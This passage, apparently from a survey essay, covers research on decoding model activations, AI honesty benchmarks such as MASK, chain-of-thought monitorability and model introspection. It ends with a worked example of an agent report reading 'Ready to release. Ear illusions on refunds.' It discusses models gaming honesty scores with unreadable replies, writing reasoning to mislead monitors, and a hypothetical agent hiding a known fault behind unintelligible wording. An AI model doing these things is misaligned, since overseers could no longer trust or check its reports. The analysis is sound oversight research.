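Oracles can recover some information that the text doesn't reveal. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a name and asked the oracle questions such as what the person's favorite food was. The oracles had no access to the biographies. For the open models, their answers were correct about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for decoders without the special training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. These scores are low but still good evidence that the oracles extracted some information from the activations.

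An oracle usually gives an answer whether or not it has found one. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model arithmetic problems and asked an oracle to predict the answers before the model wrote them. The oracle's answers included 10 and 12 for every problem, even when the true answer was −8369.

They also gave a model math problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary measurement, and picked out 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning on both kinds. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether anything was missing for both kinds of problem. The activations at those phrases may not have recorded the difference, but the result is what one would expect if the oracle relied mostly on the words.

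Jakkli and colleagues call this *text inversion*. The oracle reconstructs the nearby text and guesses from it. An oracle is also a capable language model with its own knowledge. On topics that Chinese models are trained to avoid, such as the Tiananmen protests, an oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than one given them. In those cases, the content came from the oracle itself.

Some of the poor results were partly due to scoring. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) looked at a test of whether an oracle could detect that a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. The original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But when they paired a case where the right answer was "yes" with one where it was "no", the oracle leaned more toward "yes" in the correct case 83% of the time.

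Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles, which were less vague and made up fewer details, but still made them up often. Repeating the question helps to catch invented details. When an oracle had to name a secret word in one test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, though only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement can't expose a consistent bias, because an oracle that always answered "10" would pass the agreement check every time.

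### False descriptions that work almost as well

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained decoders in a different way. One model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Another, the *reconstructor*, receives only the English and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that makes the rebuilding accurate. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the score is

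$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their decoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The decoded text can identify states that affect what a model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway through a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the decoded text mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to other words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

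In a more impressive test, the prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the decoded text, and altering Claude's activations to match, made odd numbers much more likely. This edit seems to have changed something like a belief about what would earn the reward, whereas the edit to the rhyme might only have made Claude more likely to write "mouse".

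Even so, many of the decoder's claims about the text Claude was reading were false. Claims about the text's theme were right 64% of the time, but claims about particular details were right only 24%.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether the training requires true descriptions. Before reinforcement learning, both parts of the decoder learn from Claude's descriptions of what a model might be thinking about as it reads a text. The researchers trained one decoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the usual descriptions, and another on descriptions in which they told Claude to make every statement false.

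| Claude's descriptions | Reconstruction score before reinforcement learning | Reconstruction score after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The decoder that started from false descriptions ended up almost as good at reconstruction, although more than 99% of its claims were false. One possible reason is that its text still tended to quote the last word correctly, which helps reconstruction a lot. Another is that the falsehoods followed a pattern. If the verbalizer regularly wrote about bread when the text was about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "bread" stood for dogs.

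Accurate reconstruction therefore shows that the English text carries information about the activation, but not that the text is true. The result may not hold for larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that reconstruction got only slightly worse when they paraphrased their decoders' text or translated it into French, which suggests that those decoders mostly rely on the ordinary meanings of words. The same check would be worth repeating on the decoder that started from false descriptions.

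Either kind of decoder would produce fluent English for GPT-5's activations at "Ear illusions" and for ZAYA1-8B's activations at the stray Chinese character for "falcon". A sentence from a decoder is therefore no evidence that the model's output has content.

### Two interpretations that fit all the behavior

Even a perfect record of a model's states and behavior might fit more than one interpretation. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) draws on Quine and Davidson to raise this objection to Chalmers's thought log. If incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there is no single correct log, and the entries depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

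Suppose GPT-5 has to decide whether to rerun a test that may be misleading. Stopping is worth 0 to it. Here are two interpretations of what it believes and wants:

| | Interpretation A | Interpretation B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the test is misleading | 20% | 80% |
| Value of rerunning a misleading test | 8 | 2 |
| Value of rerunning a sound test | −1 | −4 |
| Expected value of rerunning | 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |

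A and B both predict that GPT-5 will rerun the test, but they attribute different beliefs to it. B assigns four times the probability that A does to the test being misleading, and divides the value of every outcome in that case by four. For the case where the test is sound, B divides the probability by four and multiplies the values by four. Probability times value is therefore the same under A and B for every outcome, so they make the same predictions about every choice the model could make. New evidence won't distinguish them either, as long as A and B match on how likely that evidence would be if the test were misleading and how likely it would be if the test were sound.

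Philosophers have proposed several constraints for choosing between such interpretations. *Rationality* requires beliefs to be coherent and actions to make sense given those beliefs. It rules out many interpretations, but A and B both satisfy it.

*Naturalness* favors simpler and less gerrymandered interpretations, and Lewis later defended a constraint of this kind. Suppose GPT-5 also makes bets for points. A can explain the bets by giving a point the same value in every case, while B can explain them only if a point is worth 16 times as much when the test is sound as when it is misleading. This difference is a good reason to prefer A. But what seems natural to people may not be natural for a model, and a strong preference for familiar categories would rule out alien content before anyone looked at the evidence.

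Interpretability tools can help most with the *causal role* constraint. Researchers might find one state in GPT-5 that changes with the evidence about the test, and another that changes with what is at stake. They could then compare the first state with its level when the model writes in plain English that something is 20% likely. This could settle whether 20% or 80% is the better answer, but only if the model represents the two quantities separately. It might store only their products, 1.6 and −0.8, since those are enough to determine its choice. In that case, nothing in the model would favor 20% over 80%, and the sensible conclusion would be that it has no definite degree of confidence about the test.

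Looking inside a model also misses any part of meaning that depends on the model's surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves just like water. A person there who was otherwise just like one of us would use the word "water" to refer to XYZ. A tool that read only internal states would give the same result for both people. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings or settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here". For GPT-5, a description such as "the test I am running" would be enough for most purposes.

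Indeterminacy isn't unique to AI, and many differences between interpretations don't matter in practice. But someone deciding whether to trust the test would want to know whether A or B was right.

### Neurons may be more readable than they seemed

Part of the case for alien content came from studies of individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that a neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Also in 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and its descriptions were poor.

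Nick Cammarata, who started the project that Bills and colleagues reported, now argues that researchers misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

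Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist, the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the word "John". In Chalmers's terms, this neuron looks incoherent if one considers only information, but is easy to understand if one considers use. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

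Neurons may also be about as good a starting point as the features that sparse autoencoders extract. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers need no more neurons than features to account for what a model does.

*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Researchers could understand most neurons individually and still understand very little of what they do together.

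The number of neurons involved is a serious obstacle to interpretation. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues showed in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that one model's predictions got only slightly worse when they kept only a small share of its neurons active for each token. A researcher writing as inneratom-ai applied the same standard to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to meet that standard fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

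These findings weaken one argument for alien content, since the poor descriptions of neurons in 2023 may have been due to poor tools. They don't show that models have no alien content. Familiar parts can combine into an unfamiliar whole, as "green", "blue" and a date combine into Goodman's "grue". A description can also fit a neuron's clearest cases but not the borderline ones, where a machine's category might differ from ours. But the neurons that nobody understands yet may represent something familiar, or nothing.

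If the neurons are readable, alien content should be easier to learn. Researchers could explain an unfamiliar category by showing how the model builds it from familiar ones, much as a philosophy student learns "grue". People could then say what the category was, even if they found it useless or too complicated to apply.

### What would turn "Ear illusions" into a statement

Suppose a decoder returns "The test is misleading" for GPT-5's activations at "Ear illusions". Researchers would first have to show that this description came from the activations. They could find passages with the same nearby words where GPT-5 had earlier seen proof that the test was sound, and check whether the decoding changed. They could also train several decoders from different starting descriptions. If one returned "The test is misleading" and another "The file is missing", at least one would be wrong, even if both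 reconstructed the activations well.

They would also need to show that GPT-5 represented the whole claim and accepted it, because the words "test" and "misleading" would appear just as readily in a decoding of "Suppose the test is misleading". One check would be to edit the decoding to "The test is sound", alter the activations to match, and see whether GPT-5 then relied on the test in several ways, such as by reporting its result and building on the code that had passed it.

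The reading would also have to predict GPT-5's behavior better than other readings do. For example, the phrase might mean "start again", which would also lead GPT-5 to rerun the test. But then GPT-5 should be as ready to discard its code as to rerun the test, whereas a model that distrusted only the test would have no reason to discard the code.

Even if all this succeeded, it might show only what GPT-5 believed when it wrote "Ear illusions". The experiments with dots showed that the activations at a piece of text can carry information that the text itself doesn't, so researchers would have to test the phrase separately from the states that accompanied it. They could put the phrase into a passage about a different test, with no other sign that the test was misleading, and look for the same internal state. If the state appeared and GPT-5 then distrusted that test, there would be a strong case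 that GPT-5 used "Ear illusions" to represent that a test was misleading. If the state appeared only in the original passage, the researchers would have found a belief, but the phrase would still have no known meaning.

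## How to treat model reports that cannot be interpreted

People usually have to act on a strange report before anyone can run experiments like these. Suppose a coding agent has prepared a new version of an online shop, and its report ends, "Ready to release. Ear illusions on refunds." The engineer reading it has to decide whether to release the new version. The table shows how she could treat the last four words.

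| If the words are | She can ask | If they mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion | Whether they are true, and whether the agent believes them | The agent lied or made a mistake |
| A sign of an internal state | How reliably they go with that state | The sign was unreliable, or she misread it |
| Noise | What caused them | She saw a message where there was none |

A lie requires an assertion or something close to one. "Ready to release" is at least close. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that an agent can make assertions only if others can sanction it, the report may not be a full assertion. But it is a definite claim, and the engineer can check whether the agent gives the same answer when she asks in other ways. She can't identify a claim in "Ear illusions on refunds", so she has nothing to compare with the agent's beliefs.

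### What an honesty test measures

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that separates honesty from accuracy. A model that repeats a common mistake is still honest if it believes what it says, and accurate beliefs do not make a model honest if it denies them.

Each of the test's 1,500 examples concerns a definite proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

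1. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that the truth would spoil. Separately, neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two further questions check related details.
2. Another language model, the judge, works out what each reply says about the proposition.
3. Software compares the statement made under pressure, $S$, with the belief given in the neutral answers, $B$. If $S \neq B$, the test records a lie.

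The judge counts a reply as a statement only if it commits the model to a claim. A reply that "some people say" the rate was low does not, so the test records it as evasive, not as a lie. If the model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the test records that the model has no belief, which also doesn't count as a lie.

Among the ten models that Ren and colleagues list, all from early 2025 or before, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. They also labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. So the test makes some mistakes even when every reply is in plain English.

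An unreadable reply gives the judge nothing to extract. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so such a reply helps the score as much as a truthful one does. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 examples:

| Model | Honest | Evasive, unreadable or no belief | Lies | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes normally | 45 | 20 | 35 | 65% |
| Writes gibberish wherever the first model lies | 45 | 55 | 0 | 100% |
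| Writes only gibberish | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The third model never lies, but it would be absurd to call it honest. Ren and colleagues also report the share of explicitly honest replies, which makes this problem visible. No model they show was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. Anyone who tries to improve the honesty score should also watch this share. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of altering a model's activations that raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on the test from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Altering activations too strongly can garble a model's text, so a higher score is an improvement only if the replies are still meaningful.

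Sometimes the test doesn't need the model to state its belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that the test uses, and in one of them the instructions privately give the model the relevant facts, so evaluators don't need to ask neutral questions to learn its belief. But the test always needs a readable statement. If GPT-5 had been told the facts and replied "Ear illusions", an evaluator would know what it had been told but couldn't tell whether it had lied.

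Words with a private meaning can cause a less obvious error, because the judge will assign them a value without noticing a problem. Suppose a model uses "watchers" only for automated graders. Under pressure, it writes that no watchers checked its work, which is true. In answer to a neutral question, it says that a person checked the work, which is also true. The judge takes "watchers" to include people and records a lie. The test can be more reliable when the model uses the word in the same private sense in both answers, because the judge then misreads both in the same way and the comparison might still come out right.

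MASK also covers only false statements, not the withholding of true ones. An agent that knew of a fault and concealed it by using words nobody could understand might be deceiving people, but MASK wouldn't detect this.

### What developers' rules cover

Developers have to decide which outputs their honesty rules apply to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and sets high standards of honesty. But the blogger Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, notes that Anthropic treats "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or a character, as one of the cases where saying something false isn't dishonest. The honesty rules therefore seem to apply to sincere assertions, where a model speaks for itself.

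OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version rests on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A line in a story a user requested isn't about any of these, so this rule also seems aimed at sincere statements.

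*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Model Spec also requires models to actively support human oversight, make their actions legible, and flag any evidence that they are misaligned or that oversight has been compromised. An agent that wrote "Ear illusions on refunds" about a real fault would fail to make its actions legible, whether or not it had been dishonest. Similarly, a doctor who writes a prescription no pharmacist can read fails in her duty even though she hasn't lied about the dose.

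A chain of thought doesn't fit easily under a rule about sincere statements, because it isn't a performance but may not be addressed to anyone either. In their safety research, Anthropic and OpenAI treat it mainly as evidence. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls the chain of thought a boon for safety researchers because they can check it, though the paper's title gives the main reason for caution. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) explains that the company's safety cases (its arguments that a system is safe enough) depend on being able to monitor models, which so far has included reading their reasoning.

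OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text. Its researchers studied two abilities that make this text less useful to a monitor: how much a model can work out without writing anything, and how far it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase the second. OpenAI acknowledges that both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

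The second trend also makes it less clear how honesty rules should apply. If a model can't shape its reasoning for a reader, a false line in it is more like a mistake than a lie. If a model can write its reasoning to give a monitor a certain impression, the reasoning is addressed to someone, so a false line could be dishonest. Such reasoning would be closer to assertion, but less reliable as evidence.

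### Readers who are wrong about text they can read

Evaluators who can't make sense of a report may fall back on people's impressions of it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people understand the role of reasoning text written in plain English. They gave school-level math problems to two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and split each chain of thought into sentences. Then they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original version.

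Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. They also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of these.

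In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model went on to discuss what it should find first. A reader might naturally guess that the target depended on an earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint, but the model could do without that one because the problem itself gives the length.

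This example suggests that the results are less damning than they sound. Deleting "Hmm" and the rest changed what the model wrote next, but the model could easily have reached the same answer another way. The participants presumably understood every sentence, and may even have been right about which facts the solution needed, but they couldn't tell from the text which words the model's next step depended on. So people's impression that "Ear illusions" obviously does nothing, or obviously marks a change of plan, is very weak evidence, even if they all agree.

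Readers can also fail to understand meaningful text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 84,396 chains of thought that 12 open models had written about competition math, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Two small language models served as readers. Each received the first part of a chain of thought that had led to a correct answer, and had to finish the problem. The researchers repeated this with longer and longer parts and averaged the results. For example, if a reader solved 20% of problems after a quarter of the text, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, its average would be 52.5%.

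More accurate models tended to write text that helped the small readers less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third for helpfulness. Longer texts generally helped more, and GPT-OSS-120B's are short.

Since all of these texts came with correct answers, the small models' trouble with GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning is poor evidence that the reasoning lacks content. It more likely leaves out steps that a weak reader needs, as an expert's notes often do. A reader's success doesn't prove that it understood the reasoning either, because it can copy an answer that appears early in the text. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this using only the text before the answer first appeared, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

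In math, the more helpful texts were also easier for weak models to check for errors. In science, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts they needed. None of the readers were people, so the results may not apply to human readers.

### Checking what models report about themselves

The engineer could ask the agent what it meant by "Ear illusions on refunds", but models can make up plausible explanations of their own behavior, and there is usually no independent record of the model's internal state to check them against.

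In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this problem by creating the internal state. To get a representation of a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when asking it about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this representation to the model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought.

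Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, noticed the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time with the best settings. It had to report noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection by reading its own answer. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

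A report from a model like this is more informative than its silence. Suppose there is an injection in half of all trials, and the model reports 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm. A report then makes an injection certain, but silence lowers its probability only from 50% to 44%. Reports would be less reliable outside the laboratory. A model with no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. If only one response in 100 involved anything unusual, only about 6% of that model's reports would be correct.

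Much of what the model said about the injections went beyond what the experiment could check. For example, it described one as "overly intense" and sometimes claimed to have an emotional reaction. Lindsey confirmed only that the model had noticed something and identified the concept, so the experiment doesn't support its other claims.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the "Ear illusions" case because it involved an out-of-place word. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer to an unrelated question and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the representation of bread into the model's activations before that answer, it tended to accept the word as intentional. So the model's response depended on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word made sense.

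Researchers could use this ability to tell a slip from a habit. If ZAYA1-8B had it, the model should disown the Chinese character for "falcon" when asked about it, because its earlier activations would have had nothing to do with falcons. If GPT-5 claimed "Ear illusions" as its own, the claim would be some evidence that the phrase reflected an earlier state. But the model in Lindsey's experiment also claimed a word it hadn't chosen, so the claim alone wouldn't show that GPT-5 had meant anything by the phrase.

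A report is much harder to validate when nobody knows what the internal state represents. Lindsey also injected random patterns, which had to be stronger to have any effect. The model reported noticing something in nine of 100 trials. For these and some other patterns of unknown meaning, it named things such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible connection. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words, though it may have noticed that something was there. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) mainly argues that a model can notice something without being able to identify it. If that is right, a model's statement that something odd is going on may deserve more trust than its description of what it noticed.

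Lindsey's method could still validate a report in unfamiliar terms if researchers had already identified the state being reported. They could inject the state that GPT-5 has when it represents a test as misleading, ask whether it notices anything, and let it answer in its own words. If it answered "ear illusions" in 40 of 100 trials with this state, and almost never with other states or without an injection, the phrase would be a fairly specific report of that state. Researchers would have to check that the injection didn't simply make the model more likely to write those words, for example by first asking for a yes or no.

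If evaluators didn't know what a model's states represented, they could inject each of 20 states ten times and see whether the model used a consistent word for each. Someone who had studied half of the answers could then try to match the other half to the states, with a 5% chance of guessing each one correctly. A score of 60% would show that the words distinguished the states, but not what any of the states represented, so the evaluators still couldn't say whether a report about the world in those words was true.

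### A worked case

Suppose the engineer's company wants to settle what to do about "Ear illusions on refunds". All the figures in this example are invented.

The first step is to rule out a fault in the software that runs the model. The engineer repeats the job 50 times with the original host and 50 times with another, because the gibberish in one set of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning largely disappeared when researchers changed hosts. The phrase turns up 31 times with the first host and 29 times with the second. Having the software discard very improbable tokens also makes no difference. If the phrase had vanished in any of these tests, she could have treated it as noise and fixed the fault.

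Next she tests whether the phrase affects what the agent does. She has the agent continue working from each version of its report 100 times.

| The end of the report | Times the agent reran the refund tests |
|---|---|
| Original | 70 |
| Phrase deleted | 30 |
| Dots in place of the phrase | 32 |
| An odd phrase from another report | 33 |

The phrase clearly makes a difference, and neither extra tokens nor general strangeness explains that difference. Even if the phrase had made no difference, the engineer should have gone on to the next step, because a phrase the agent ignores can still be useful to an observer.

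She then looks for a person or tool that can predict from the phrase what is going on. A colleague who reads old reports suspects that the phrase tends to appear when a refund test used a simulated payment service instead of the real one. They check this on reports the colleague hasn't seen. The phrase appears in 84% of the reports where the service was simulated and in 12% of the others. They might have got the same idea sooner from an activation decoder, but they would have had to check it in the same way.

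Suppose that 5% of all refund tests use a simulated service. The probability that this one did, given the phrase, is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.84}{0.05 \times 0.84 + 0.95 \times 0.12} \approx 0.27$$

Suppose checking takes ten hours of work and a bad release wastes 100. Without any information from the report, the engineer should expect to lose five hours by releasing unchecked, which is less than checking would take. The phrase raises the expected loss to 27 hours, so the engineer should check. The service was still probably real, and it would be wrong to record that the agent had reported a simulated one.

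The last step is to decide what to attribute to the agent. So far, the engineer can say that the phrase is a sign of simulated tests. To find out whether the agent *believes* that the service was simulated, she can ask it in plain English, in several ways, and check whether its choices fit its answers. She should ask the copy that wrote the report, with its work still in context, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's degree of belief can change as it reasons. If the agent consistently answers that the service was simulated and declines to rely on the tests, she has good reason to attribute that belief to it, whatever the phrase means.

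If the agent had this belief when it wrote the report, "Ready to release" looks dishonest, or at least careless. The agent doesn't get credit for disclosing the problem in the next four words, since no one could have been expected to understand them. The company also couldn't tell its customers that its system had warned of the fault.

The phrase "Ear illusions" could later become a proper report if the company instructed the agent to write it whenever a test used a simulated service, and the agent reliably did so. Everyone who knew of the instruction would then understand the phrase as a definite claim, and the engineer could check it for truth and honesty like any other statement, although it would be simpler to have the agent write "simulated service".

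### The costs of being wrong

If the engineer ignores a real warning, the shop may release software that loses customers' refunds. The harm could be far worse if the system ran a power grid, or if the ignored phrase were the only sign that a model was working around its instructions. The first precautions take little effort. A company can keep the original text, note which strange phrases recur, and look more closely at work that contains them, without deciding what any of them means.

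Inventing a report can be just as harmful. The engineer might take "Ear illusions on refunds" to mean that the refund problems were only apparent, and release the software more confidently than if she had seen no such words. She might instead take the phrase as an admission that the agent had faked the tests, and have it retrained for something it hadn't done. Retraining the agent not to write the phrase could also remove a useful warning sign while the simulated tests continued.

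Invented reports are especially likely when another model summarizes the first model's work. A fluent summary might turn the phrase into "minor display issues with refunds", and a manager who saw only the summary would have no reason to doubt it. Summaries should therefore quote strange wording exactly and mark it as not understood.

How much evidence the engineer needs depends on what she wants to do. A 27% chance of a fault justifies ten hours of checking, but it isn't nearly enough to justify changing the agent's training, assuring a customer that the refunds work, or accusing the agent of lying.
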